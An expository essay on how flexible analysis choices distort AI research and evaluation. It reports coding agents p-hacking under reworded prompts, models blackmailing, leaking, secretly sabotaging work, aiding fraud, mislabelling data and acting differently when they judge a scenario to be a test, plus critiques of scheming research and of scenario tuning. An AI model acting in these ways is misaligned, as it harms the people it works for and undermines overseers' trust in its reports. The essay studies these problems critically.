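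Being able to repeat an analysis easily can help honest researchers too. Bertran and colleagues gave agents the written specification of one human team from the referee project and let them depart from it where they saw good reason. The estimates clustered around the team's original result, so the choices the team had not written down evidently mattered little in that case. Another study's results might depend heavily on such choices, and the researchers could find out before they publish.

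### What agents refuse and what they accept

Asher, Malzahn and colleagues (2026), in *Do Claude Code and Codex p-hack?*, studied when agents refuse to search for a desired result. In 640 sessions, two coding agents analysed data from four published political science studies that had found little or no effect. According to Balani and Panda's summary in *Reporting Under Pressure* (2026), the agents refused direct requests for significant findings, calling them scientific misconduct, and their estimates stayed stable. But when a prompt described the same search as a way to report uncertainty, the agents tried many specifications and inflated the result, especially where the study's design left the most choices open.

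The wording worked because it resembled good practice. A specification curve also requires running many versions of an analysis, but the analyst reports the whole range of results, not just one end of it as a p-hacker does. An agent can't distinguish the two if it objects to suspicious words in a request but doesn't check what the user will do with the output.

*AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) looks separately at the numbers an agent produces and the verdict it writes about them. It uses the data from the immigration project described earlier, in which human teams tested whether immigration reduces support for social programmes. Claude Code (with Claude Opus 4.7) and Codex (with GPT-5.5) each analysed the data 20 times under each set of instructions.

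With neutral instructions, Claude Code concluded that the data supported the hypothesis in 2 of 20 runs. When told to explore defensible alternatives and select the results that "most closely align" with the hypothesis, it reached that conclusion in 18 of 20. Its estimates changed much less. The average share that were negative and significant, as the hypothesis predicts, rose from 19% to 26%, which could be due to chance. A developer would have to compare both the estimates and the conclusions to see this difference. Codex's conclusions changed less than Claude Code's, with the number supporting the hypothesis rising from 3 of 20 to 5.

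*AI Coding Agents Rival Human Methodological Diversity in Social Science*, an earlier draft of the same study, attributes Claude Code's change mainly to missing decision rules. In neutral runs, 11 of Claude Code's 20 plans included a rule for what would count as support, such as at least four of six estimates being negative and significant. With the confirmatory instruction, only eight did. At least ten of the 12 runs without a rule under that instruction found support.

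Missing rules can't be the whole explanation. Since 18 runs found support and only 12 had no rule, at least six of the eight runs with a rule must have found support. None of the 11 neutral runs with a rule did. In a few cases, the draft shows how this happened. One run set aside the non-significant test that its own plan required and instead counted how many estimates pointed in the right direction. A rule stated in advance is therefore useful only if someone checks that the agent applied it.

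Numbers and verdicts are also less separate than the headline result suggests, because the confirmatory instruction changed Claude Code's methods considerably. For example, the share of its models that controlled for a country's type of welfare system fell from 65% to 25%. These changes didn't move the estimates much in this dataset, but they might in another.

Alizadeh and colleagues also told the agents that they were researchers who believed immigration strongly reduces support for social programmes and who favoured tougher immigration laws. Supportive verdicts rose from 2 to 5 of 20 runs for Claude Code and from 3 to 4 of 20 for Codex. Neither increase is statistically significant, but 20 runs are too few to rule out a moderate effect.

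### Why other agents barely responded to framing

Another experiment from June 2026 found that framing made little difference. In *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*, Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 reanalyse the original or replication data for 180 published studies, and got usable results for 169. The model reached the original study's conclusion in 82% of studies when told to be a supportive analyst, 77% when told to be a sceptical one and 80% with neutral instructions. Its estimate came close to the original effect size in 24% of studies with either supportive or neutral instructions, and in 28% with sceptical ones.

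Claude Code also ran on Opus 4.7 when its verdicts went from 10% to 90% support, so a difference between models can't explain the disagreement. The instructions are a more likely reason. Holtdirk and colleagues told the model either to expect the claim to hold up or to question it, but they also told it to choose one analysis, report whatever that showed and remain "fair". The model could favor the claim only where a choice was ambiguous. Alizadeh and colleagues told their agents to try alternatives and pick the ones that fitted. In the other experiments too, a stated belief or a hint about plausibility changed little, while an instruction to search and select changed a lot.

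The data also differed. Holtdirk and colleagues used published claims, many of which rest on a visible effect, so a fair analyst should usually find it, whatever their temperament. The experiments with large shifts mostly used weak or disputed effects, where the choice of method can decide the answer. Holtdirk and colleagues also ran each analysis five times and took the majority conclusion, which hides occasional runs where the framing changed the result.

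The model recovered the original effect sizes almost as often when it saw only the abstract, so the methods and conclusions in the published papers seem less important for keeping it on track than one might expect. However, the researchers tested this with neutral instructions, and an abstract usually states the conclusion anyway. Giving the same model the search-and-select instruction on the same 180 studies would resolve much of this uncertainty.

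Balani and Panda's own experiment shows that one-sided instructions can also distort a report in a direction the user didn't ask for. They gave a model fixed summaries of statistical results and collected 480 responses under four instructions. When the summary showed a real effect and the user demanded brutal criticism and only weaknesses, 29 of 30 responses wrongly cast doubt on the effect. When the study was too small to settle the question and the user wanted every possible sign of significance, all 30 responses misstated the result, but most did so by stating too confidently that there was no effect.

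When an apparent effect was really due to the length of the responses being studied, none of 120 reports reached the wrong conclusion under any instruction. The summary explicitly flagged that problem, which probably made it hard to evade. Balani and Panda used only one summary for each kind of data, so 30 identical failures show that the model fails reliably on that summary but are little evidence of how often it would fail on others.

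### Grading criteria that change after the outputs arrive

Balani and Panda used an AI grader to count these errors, and their results show how much a count depends on the grader's instructions. They told it to mark a response as changed "only" in tone if its conclusion remained essentially correct. When the effect was real and the criticism was brutal, the grader marked 29 responses as having the wrong conclusion and all 30 as changed only in tone. So 29 responses got both marks, even though the definitions make the two nearly contradictory. Similarly, a grader told to ignore overconfidence about a missing effect would have passed most of the 30 responses about the small study.

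Balani and Panda also cite a 2026 study by Hwang and colleagues, who asked 14 AI graders about the same content in a positive and a negative form. This is like asking whether an answer is accurate, then whether it is inaccurate. Some graders contradicted themselves in as many as 66% of cases, and gave reasons for both judgements. A developer who tries both wordings and keeps the one whose grades look right is making a choice much like choosing between labelling prompts.

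People change their criteria too. Shankar and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, built a tool that helps developers write grading criteria and find automatic graders that agree with their own marks. The nine practitioners who tried it needed criteria to grade the outputs, but grading changed their minds about the criteria. The researchers called this "criteria drift" and concluded that people can't fully specify some criteria before seeing a model's outputs.

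Developers shouldn't avoid revising criteria after reading outputs, because a criterion written without seeing them may reward the wrong thing. The danger is in using the revised criteria to decide whether a model has improved. Suppose an old and a new chatbot each pass 70 out of 100 test questions. Staff read the new model's 30 failures, decide that ten are acceptable because the answers are long but useful, and rewrite the rule about length, which raises the new model's score to 80.

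Regrading the old model with the revised rule is an obvious first step, and it may raise that model's score too. But the comparison still favours the new model, because staff wrote the exception after reading only the new model's failures. Had they read the old model's 30 failures with the same sympathy, they might have found ten that were acceptable for some other reason. A fairer comparison would have people write the revised criteria from both models' answers, without knowing which model wrote which, and then apply them to new questions.

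## Revising scenarios when AI behaviour is being studied

Researchers also study how models behave by writing a situation, putting a model in it and recording what it does. They may want to know whether the model bargains fairly, answers a survey like a typical voter or breaks rules under pressure. Because they write the situation, they can rewrite it when the result looks wrong.

### Experiments without an answer key

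A benchmark limits this freedom because its questions have right answers. Staff can reword an arithmetic question, but the sum stays the same, so a higher score still means more correct answers. There is no answer key for how readily a model gives in to pressure, so a researcher can't tell from the result which wording was better. A held-out test doesn't help either because, as Vaccaro points out in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026), there is nothing to hold out "when the experiment is the evaluation".

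Revising an experiment on an AI system is also as cheap as rewording a labelling prompt. At one cent a reply, a team could try 1,000 versions with 20 replies each for $200. The same search with human participants paid $2 each would cost $40,000.

Published work usually omits the abandoned versions. A paper can report results from one model without mentioning the others its authors tried, or include a prompt without mentioning that it was the fifteenth version. Publishing the code lets other people repeat the final version but doesn't show the earlier ones, which is one reason Vaccaro wants researchers to register their plans and disclose their pilot work.

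To show how much such choices can matter, Vaccaro tested models for anchoring, the tendency to be pulled toward a number seen earlier. Psychologists usually measure it with an index:

(typical estimate after a high number − typical estimate after a low number) / (high number − low number).

If people guess that a river is 1,300 km long after seeing the number 1,500, and 800 km after seeing 500, the index is 500 / 1,000 = 0.5. Human results typically fall between 0.3 and 0.6.

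Vaccaro combined nine models, three system prompts, three sizes of anchor, three ways of presenting it, five questions and two rules for handling extreme answers, for a total of 2,430 versions of the experiment. The anchoring index ranged from strongly negative, meaning that estimates moved away from the anchor, to above 1, well beyond the human range. Depending on the version they chose, a researcher could have reported human-like anchoring, no anchoring or the reverse, and defended the design in each case.

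Reporting several models doesn't remove the problem, because researchers can also choose which models to report. Nine models in three families allow up to 27 trios with one model from each family, and each trio could go with any of 270 combinations of the other choices. A claim that three models from different families all show anchoring is therefore a weaker robustness check than it seems.

Vaccaro calls the demonstration illustrative and takes no position on whether models show anchoring. Some of the spread in results may be real, since an anchor should have little effect on a question the model can already answer. Some of the most extreme of the 2,430 results will also be flukes. The experiment shows how far a researcher could steer a result, but it doesn't measure how far researchers have done so in practice.

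Noël (2026) gives an example from safety research in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*. To measure whether a model registers that it is being tested, researchers compare its internal activity on prompts that announce a test with its activity on ordinary prompts. They then score how well that difference separates new examples of each kind. Two published studies disagreed about whether this score rises or falls as models get larger.

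Noël wrote six framings that announced a test and six that suggested ordinary use, then tried all 36 pairs with the same task text. On four sizes of the Chinese model Qwen2.5, the score rose with size for 21 pairs and fell for 15. Changing only the ordinary framing could move the correlation between size and score from −0.82 to +0.94. Both published results fall within the range these pairs produced. Noël assumes that both teams chose their wording in good faith.

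Four models are very few for a correlation, but chance is not the main explanation. The trends were similar when Noël recalculated them on separate halves of the test items, and two other families of models also gave correlations of both signs. Adding test items would not help much. On a scale where 1 means that a measure compares models perfectly, a design with one wording scored 0.018. Unlimited test items would raise that only to about 0.02, while unlimited wordings would raise it to about 0.54. A team that adds items but keeps one wording mostly measures that wording's effect more precisely.

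### Simulated survey respondents

Some researchers ask models to answer surveys in place of people, and market research companies now sell panels of these "synthetic" respondents. These experiments do have a kind of answer key, because researchers can compare the models' replies with those of real people.

In *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, Cummins (2025) cites an encouraging study by Hewitt and colleagues. GPT-4 simulated 70 survey experiments, and its estimated effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones. Cummins wanted to know how much such agreement depends on the set-up.

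He first simulated 85 people who had answered questions about racial preferences and about whether people get what they deserve. The 252 versions of the simulation differed in the model, its settings, how much information it was given about each person, and whether it received the questions together or one at a time. He checked whether each version ranked the people correctly, reproduced the spread of their answers, and reproduced the correlation between their answers on the two subjects. Versions that did well on one check often did badly on another.

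Cummins then reran part of a well-known study by Argyle and colleagues in 66 ways. The original study compared how answers to different questions go together in real and simulated people. The correlation between the two patterns ranged from 0.23 to 0.84 across versions, which means the simulated pattern accounted for between about 5% and about 71% of the variation in the human one.

A researcher who picks the best version and keeps using it can't check whether it still works on questions that nobody has put to real people, which are the main use people want simulated respondents for. Cummins's first study gives a reason to doubt that it would, since success on one measure poorly predicted success on another, even for the same 85 people.

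Simulated political surveys show which results are more likely to hold up. In *The Prompt Is the Analytic Choice*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Crainic, Yee and Koh simulated answers to three questions from the 2024 American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey. They identified 2,592 combinations of model, persona, question framing, system prompt tone, randomness setting and number of worked examples, and ran 600 specifications across six models.

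The simulated difference between Democrats and Republicans was in the right direction in 95% of specifications for two of the questions and 83% for the third, but its size was much less reliable. On the well-posed questions, the simulated gap was 1.7 to 2.2 times the real one, so a campaign that relied on it would greatly overestimate how divided voters are.

The choice that mattered most depended on the question. On gun control, the framing of the question accounted for 16% of the variation in the answers and the choice of model for 6.5%. On the other two questions, the choice of model mattered most. A researcher who tested several framings because of the gun control results could therefore still miss the main source of variation on the next subject. The most stable finding was the direction of the party gap, which most Americans could have stated without a simulation.

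### Scenarios written to find misbehaviour

With simulated voters, researchers usually hope that the model will resemble people. In safety research, the expected answer may be that the model misbehaves.

The best-known example is Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025). It tested 16 models from several companies in the role of an email agent at a fictional firm, with a chance to blackmail an executive or leak documents. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick never did so with the same prompt, but did in 12% of runs after a small addition to the prompt.

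Anthropic openly said that its researchers had repeatedly revised the prompts for these scenarios to make two Claude models more likely to misbehave, and had written the story so that the model seemed to have no acceptable way to reach its goal. In *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*, the blogger thezvi quotes one of them, Aengus Lynch, as saying that the team had iterated hundreds of prompts on Claude and was then "shocked" that they also worked on other companies' models.

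Because of this search, the 96% rate for Claude Opus 4 is almost no evidence of how often it would blackmail anyone in ordinary work. The results for other companies' models are somewhat stronger evidence, since the researchers had not fitted the scenario to them. The results are still not a fair ranking, because, as Anthropic noted, a similar search on another company's model might have found situations in which that model misbehaves and Claude doesn't.

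Control versions of the scenarios kept the opportunity to do harm but removed the pressures on the model. No model blackmailed anyone in them, and only one run, by Llama 4 Maverick, leaked information. Something in the pressures, not chance, therefore caused the misbehaviour, and the hundreds of discarded prompts don't weaken that conclusion.

Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, reported four more kinds of failure in newer models: secretly sabotaging work, helping a user conceal fraud, mislabelling data and coaching an employee to leak information. They published their transcripts and named the models they had used to refine most of the scenarios. An AI auditor ran each main scenario 20 times per model.

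In the sabotage scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered with the work in 11 of 20 runs, Kimi K2.6 did so in one, and ten other models never did. Lynch and colleagues had developed the scenario mainly on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. This may partly explain Gemini's high rate, but developing the scenario on a model did not guarantee a high rate, since Opus 4.5 never interfered secretly. Twenty runs are also too few to estimate the rates precisely. Eleven out of 20 is compatible with a true rate from about 34% to 74%, and none out of 20 with a rate of up to about 16%.

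The mislabelling work came closer to a controlled experiment. Models judged whether another model had followed its instructions, and the correct label was always the same. The researchers changed only what they told the judge about how developers would use its labels. Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in 74% of cases under one description and 3% under the opposite one. Lynch and colleagues had chosen transcripts likely to matter to Claude models, so the comparison with other companies' models is weak. But the difference between the two conditions is good evidence that the stated use affected the labels.

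### The comparison with ape-language research

In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), all at the UK AI Security Institute, criticised research on "scheming", in which an AI covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers don't want. They compared this research to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes.

Washoe, a chimpanzee, learned 132 signs and once signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. Researchers treated such moments as evidence of real language, but they had not counted how often apes produced meaningless combinations. The psychologist Herb Terrace then recorded every exchange between his chimpanzee, Nim, and the trainers. He found that the trainers had been cueing the signs without noticing, and that Nim's longest "sentence" was a repetitive 16-sign demand for an orange. Funding for the field collapsed after he published.

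Summerfield and colleagues see four weaknesses in work on scheming: reliance on anecdotes, a lack of hypotheses and control conditions, unclear theory, and exaggerated interpretation. They also think researchers who worry about AI are prone to read too much into alarming behaviour, especially because a small, close-knit group writes most of the papers.

Examples from Summerfield and colleagues show why the details matter. In one famous anecdote, GPT-4 deceived a worker on the odd-job site TaskRabbit into solving a puzzle meant to keep out bots, but people who repeat it often leave out that a researcher suggested the site and did the browsing. In another study, researchers told a model to answer badly and it obeyed, which is weak evidence that models hide their abilities without being told to. Summerfield and colleagues also suggest retelling a menacing story with harmless content. Some studies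 of shutdown have much the same structure as an unthreatening story in which a model recommends one dessert on instruction, learns that another is better and then wavers between them.

Critics object that the blackmail scenario excluded other ways of reaching the goal and put strong pressure on the model, so it reveals little about what the model would do in a less contrived situation. They are right that it reveals little about how often models would blackmail people in such situations. The charge that studies lack controls applies less well here, because Anthropic's control versions rule out the simplest alternative, that models occasionally blackmail people for no reason. The controls do not show whether the model wanted anything or was continuing a story as the plot suggested, a possibility Anthropic also acknowledged.

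The comparison with apes is also limited, because cueing matters less when the concern is harm rather than ability. Terrace's finding that trainers were cueing Nim undermined most of the case that Nim used language. But if a particular set of emails leads an agent to blackmail someone, the same emails at a real company could do so too, whether the agent has a motive or is playing a part. Summerfield and colleagues answer that a model that is only following instructions is much less worrying than one that forms harmful goals unprompted. They are right about the model's future behaviour, but the person it blackmails is harmed in either case.

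Some researchers argue that the possible consequences are so serious that any evidence of scheming should count. Summerfield and colleagues reply that the stakes should not change how anyone assesses the evidence. I think a company can reasonably take precautions on weak evidence when the harm would be great, as long as it doesn't describe the evidence as strong.

### Existence and frequency

The forum post *Contrived evaluations are useful evaluations* defends the blackmail research by arguing that it was meant to show that the behaviour can occur, and under what conditions, rather than how models typically behave. For that purpose, making hundreds of attempts is no more of a problem than loading a model bridge until it breaks.

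Revising a scenario differs from p-hacking because researchers can fix the final scenario and run it again. A p-hacked result tends to disappear in new data, while 96 cases of blackmail in 100 runs can't be due to chance. Rerunning matters because a single alarming reply could be. If a team tries 500 prompts and each has a 1 in 500 chance of producing an alarming reply by accident, the team has a 63% chance of seeing at least one. That reply is real, but it shows a stable tendency only if the same prompt produces more like it.

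An existence claim needs only one situation in which the model reliably misbehaves. A frequency claim needs the rate across all the situations that the model meets in use:

overall rate = Σ P(s) × P(misbehaviour | s),

where P(s) is the share of uses in which situation s arises. A scenario study estimates the second term for one s, which the researchers chose because that term was large. It provides no estimate of P(s).

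Suppose a situation equivalent to the blackmail scenario came up once in every 10 million uses. A model that misbehaved in 96% of such cases would do so about 96 times in a billion uses. That rate is tiny, but a company with a billion users might still want to prevent the misbehaviour. The experiment would have given the same 96% even if the situation never came up in actual use, in which case the number of incidents would be zero.

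Contrived scenarios can also understate how often a model misbehaves. When Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the blackmail scenario was a test, the model blackmailed in 55% of the runs where it said the situation was real and 6.5% of the runs where it said it was a test.

Since then, a few real incidents have made the existence claim more convincing. Lynch and colleagues cite an autonomous agent that published a personal attack on a volunteer software maintainer who had rejected its code. In the July 2026 incident at the AI Security Institute, described earlier, a model also affected real people. Neither incident shows how often such behaviour occurs. Estimating that would require sampling situations from actual use without first looking at how the model behaved in them.

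As a middle option, the forum post suggests measuring how long it takes people to get a model to misbehave. This would make searches comparable and give the abandoned attempts some value. But the result depends on the searchers' skill, and it is more informative about deliberate misuse than about how often a model will go wrong by accident.

The post also shows how easily people can exaggerate a careful result when they repeat it. It gives blackmail rates above 80% for all models, but in Anthropic's main test only seven of the 16 reached 80%, and five were at 51% or below. Summerfield and colleagues later made the general point that caveats in the original work don't stop others from citing it as stronger evidence than it is.

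### Softening a scenario until the model passes

A company that wants to release a model has the opposite incentive. If the model fails a safety scenario, staff can object that the story was unrealistic, often correctly, because nearly every invented scenario is unrealistic in some way. They then revise the scenario and run the test again.

Developers who look for flaws in a scenario after a model fails would rarely look for them after it passes. This uneven scrutiny can produce a clean result by luck alone. If a model misbehaves in 5% of runs and developers run each version of the scenario 20 times, they have a 74% chance of getting a clean result within three versions, even if no revision makes the scenario any milder.

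None of the published studies described here shows a developer doing this on purpose, but they show how much ordinary revisions can change a score. In the scenario about leaking information, Claude Opus 4.5 never disclosed anything to outsiders itself in 20 runs. Lynch and colleagues explain that this is partly because the scenario was changed, and that earlier versions produced higher rates. They had a sensible reason for the final design, which tests whether the model discloses information on its own. A company with the same reason could have reported the zero without mentioning the earlier rates.

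Technical settings also affect the results. In the mislabelling experiment, an output limit cut off some of Claude Opus 4.8's answers before it gave a label. Raising the limit increased its measured error rate from 50% to 74%. Stricter labelling instructions reduced Claude Mythos Preview's rate of wrong labels from 86% to 7%, but about three-quarters of its replies then contained no valid label, mostly because it refused to give one. Anthropic considers refusal acceptable, so this is a real improvement, but a reader who saw only the 7% would think the model was a far more useful judge than it was.

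A scoring rule can hide misbehaviour too. Thomson, in *Prism automating science of evals research*, describes how AI agents investigated the 2025 blackmail test. After small changes to the prompt, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 used more indirect forms of blackmail, which the test's own scorers missed. In one small comparison, a separate check found blackmail in all 25 transcripts it sampled both before and after a change, while the share with a direct threat fell from 80% to 56%. A developer who relied on the original scorers could sincerely report that the change had made the model safer.

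A clean result on a revised scenario therefore shows only that the model behaved well in that version, under that scoring rule. The result is stronger evidence if the developer fixed the scenario and the scoring rule before the first run, or if people who expected the model to fail wrote the scenario. Lynch and colleagues want researchers to build fixed, shared scenarios that don't favour any model or company, which would make them harder to tune in either direction. But developers can train on a shared scenario once it is public. Thomson notes that many Anthropic models now score at or near zero on the 2025 blackmail test, whose code Anthropic released with the results. As with the honeypot tests described earlier, the low scores don't show whether the models behave better in general or only in this kind of story.

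## Choosing which evaluations to run and report

Most people learn how good a new model is from a table in which its developer compares its benchmark scores with those of rival models. The developer chooses the benchmarks, the questions, the software around the model, the number of attempts, the scoring rule, the version of the model to test and the rivals to list. The developer could defend nearly all of these choices, and most of the choices can raise the published score without any change to the model.

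### From a model to a published score

The software that lets a model use tools often has the largest effect on its score. Epoch AI reports that changing this software moved the score of the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking by up to 15% on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real programming problems, more than the 11% for GPT-5. The interface used to connect to the model also matters, and the Chinese company MiniMax reported a gap of 23 percentage points on one benchmark between its own interface and a standard one.

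Testers should use the same software for every model when comparing models, and the best software for each model when measuring what it can do. A developer that gives its own model the best set-up and its rivals the standard one does neither. This can happen without intent to mislead, as when Anthropic tested Claude for political balance with a system prompt that asked for balance, but tested GPT-5 without one.

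Prompt wording mattered less when Epoch AI tested OpenAI's gpt-oss on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 science questions. Different wordings and randomness settings gave average scores from 74% to 80%. With so few questions, the standard error of a 77% score is about 3 points, so the differences may be due to chance. A developer who published only the 80% would still have reported a score about 3 points above the middle of the range.

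Leaving out questions can also change a score. OpenAI ran its o3 and o4-mini models on only 477 of SWE-bench Verified's 500 problems because of technical difficulties. If a model solved 70% of the 477, its score on all 500 could be anywhere from 66.8% to 71.4%, depending on how many of the other 23 it solved. The number of attempts allowed can change a score far more. A model with a 40% chance of solving a problem on each independent try has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in five tries.

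Even when a question has one right answer, testers must choose what deserves credit. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) examined how models reached correct answers to hard questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry. One question gave the product of six consecutive primes and asked for the primes. A model estimated their size from the product's sixth root and tested nearby numbers until a sequence matched, avoiding the number theory the question was meant to test. Such shortcuts produced 8.2% to 44.1% of the answers counted as correct, depending on the model.

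GPT-5.5 scored higher than Kimi K3 (48.1% to 46.9%) when only the final answer counted, but lower (38.0% to 41.7%) when answers reached by shortcuts got no credit. Neither ranking is secure, because the first gap is small and the AI judges missed 39% of the shortcuts that human experts found. Which scoring rule is better also depends on what the score is for, since someone who just needs the six primes is no worse off if the model finds them by searching.

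### When developers replace a benchmark

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that experts reviewed 138 problems that o3 did not solve consistently. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems, which is 16% of the benchmark. Most of the faults were tests that rejected correct solutions.

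OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could reproduce details of some problems or their solutions from memory. Gemini wrote out the exact correction for one task when given little more than its name. This is strong evidence that the models had seen those problems in training, though it doesn't show how much this raised their scores.

The review of faulty tests was less even-handed, because the experts looked only at problems a model often failed. They were therefore likely to find tests that were too strict and miss tests that were too lenient. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* points to a possible strategic motive, since a benchmark that models have memorised can make rivals look better. But OpenAI's evidence implicated its own model too, and other companies can check the problems for themselves.

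OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, on which the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. It then reviewed that benchmark too, estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and withdrew its recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. This time the reviewers also looked for lenient tests, which human experts judged the most common fault in 9.4% of the tasks.

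If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passes 80.3% of all the tasks must pass at least a third of the broken ones. It could do so because a test is lenient, because it guesses an unstated requirement, or because it has memorized the answer. None of these demonstrates the programming skill readers would assume the score measures.

### Picking the best of many versions

Developers usually make several versions of a new model and use test scores to decide which to release. The chosen version's score tends to be too high, because a version is more likely to be chosen if luck raised its score.

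*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) measured this luck on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where users vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard. The researchers entered two identical copies of one Cohere model. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, and four entries from other developers ranked between them. The margins of error were about ±21 points, which corresponds to a standard deviation σ of about 11.

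If a company tests N equally good versions and reports the best score, that score will exceed the true value on average by roughly

σ√(2 ln N)

when N is very large. For smaller numbers the formula overstates the effect, so the table also gives more exact values, which assume that the errors are independent and follow a bell curve.

| Equally good versions tested | Rough formula | More exact average inflation | Arena points if σ = 11 |
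|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.2σ | 0.6σ | 6 |
| 10 | 2.1σ | 1.5σ | 17 |
| 27 | 2.6σ | 2.0σ | 22 |
| 50 | 2.8σ | 2.2σ | 25 |

Singh and colleagues found that Meta had 27 private model versions on the Arena in the run-up to its Llama 4 release in April 2025, and another 16 on a separate leaderboard for models that handle images. Google had ten on the main leaderboard. Companies could see how each version did and publish only the one they preferred.

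Real versions are rarely equally good, which makes the inflation smaller. If their true quality has a standard deviation of τ, the measured scores have a standard deviation of √(σ² + τ²), and luck accounts for a fraction σ² / (σ² + τ²) of the winner's lead over the average version. With σ = 11, τ = 22 and 27 versions, the winner would lead by about 49 points, of which about 10 would be luck and 39 a real advantage with Arena voters.

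This distinction resolves part of the dispute that followed. In a simulation, Singh and colleagues found that testing 20 versions raised the best score by about 50 points, although a summary in the same paper gives about 100 points for ten versions. LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the simulated spread between versions was arbitrary, and put the effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. With 3,000 votes, the standard error of a score (σ) would be about 6 points, so the best of 50 equally good versions would score about 14 points too high. But LMArena was estimating only the effect of luck, while the simulation counted the winner's whole lead, including any real advantage.

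LMArena also objected that the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error, so their scores did not really differ. That is correct, but a company that is allowed to keep the higher of two such scores still gains from the difference. The gap was larger when Cohere entered two different versions of a bigger model, which scored 1097 and 1059. Chance probably doesn't explain all of that gap.

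### What the Llama 4 score measured

LMArena argued that it is good for a leaderboard to help companies find their best model. This is reasonable if the public then gets that model. According to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, Meta's experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick ranked second on the Arena, behind Gemini 2.5 Pro, but users found that the downloadable version lacked its expressive answers full of emojis. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, LMArena said Meta should have made clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to human voters.

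The score belonged to a different model from the one Meta released, and better statistics would not have solved that problem. Voters may well have preferred the experimental model's answers, and another 10,000 votes could have confirmed it. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that Llama 4's results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*.

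The leaderboard, now called Arena, has since changed its rules. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), Arena began in September 2025 to mark a score as "preliminary" if the company had tested the model anonymously before release. The mark stays until the public version has enough votes. New votes help correct for luck because they weren't used to choose the winner. But if Arena pools them with the old votes, some inflation remains. An 11-point excess after 3,000 votes would fall to about 7 after 2,000 new ones.

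Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* sets out the current rules. A company that wants a score listed before a model's full release must confirm in writing that it will release the same model, and Arena removes the score if it doesn't. Companies may still test several private versions, with no stated limit, and receive the results privately. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to limit each company to about three at a time and to publish every score permanently. Without such a rule, readers can't tell how many versions a company tested before choosing the one it listed.

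Private tests also give companies examples of what Arena users ask. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the leaderboard's data. When the researchers added Arena data to a model's fine-tuning, its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena objected that the related test uses only 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the gain on the Arena itself might be quite different. That is a fair caution about the size of the gain, but the Arena is no longer a fully held-out test for a company that trains on its users' questions.

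### Using the same test again and again

Luck can raise a model's test score more when the developer uses each score to design the next version than when they only pick the best of several versions. The model may overfit, which means it fits the quirks of one test and does no better on others.

Suppose a test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions with hidden answers, and someone submits 1,000 sets of random guesses. The best set should score about 55%. The person can use all 1,000 scores to do much better, by reversing the answers in every set that scored below 50% and then answering each question by majority vote among the sets. The resulting answers would score about 79% on this test but 50% on a new one.

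In 2015, Blum and Hardt described an attack of this kind, and Dwork and colleagues worked out how to reuse a test safely. Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, reports a new score only when it clearly beats the best so far, so someone who submits random guesses learns almost nothing from most of them.

Researchers who later looked for this damage found surprisingly little. In 2019, Recht and colleagues built new versions of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two image collections on which researchers had been testing models for years. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) reports that accuracy fell by 3–15% on the new CIFAR-10 and 11–14% on the new ImageNet, but the models ranked in the same order. Differences between the old and new images seemed to explain most of the drop. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) cites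 another 2019 study, in which Roelofs and colleagues examined more than 100 machine-learning competitions and found little evidence of severe overfitting.

Fregonara and colleagues deliberately broke the usual rule against using the test itself to choose a model's settings. They trained 36,000 small models for image and language tasks, choosing among 30 combinations of settings each time. They made each choice once with a separate set of examples and once with the test. Choosing on the test reliably raised scores, but for 20 of the 24 pairings of model and benchmark in their main results, the average gain was smaller than the ordinary variation between reruns. The ranking of the models barely changed.

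On the image tasks, both methods picked the same settings in more than 40% of runs, so tuning on the test made no difference in those runs. On a language task, they matched in only about 12%. Fregonara and colleagues conclude that researchers should disclose when they tune on a test. This is sensible because a model tuned this way has an unfair advantage over one that isn't. But the largest language model in the study had about 142 million parameters (adjustable numbers), far fewer than a modern chatbot, and 30 tries is a small search for an AI agent.

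Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) tested such agents in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*. An agent running on Claude Opus tried many ways of training a model, guided by the model's scores on one set of examples. A second agent then had to match the result with only the training data and a summary of at most 32 tokens, or roughly two dozen words. It largely succeeded across eight datasets. A summary that short can describe a good method but can't record the quirks of thousands of test examples, which may be why reusing tests has done so little harm.

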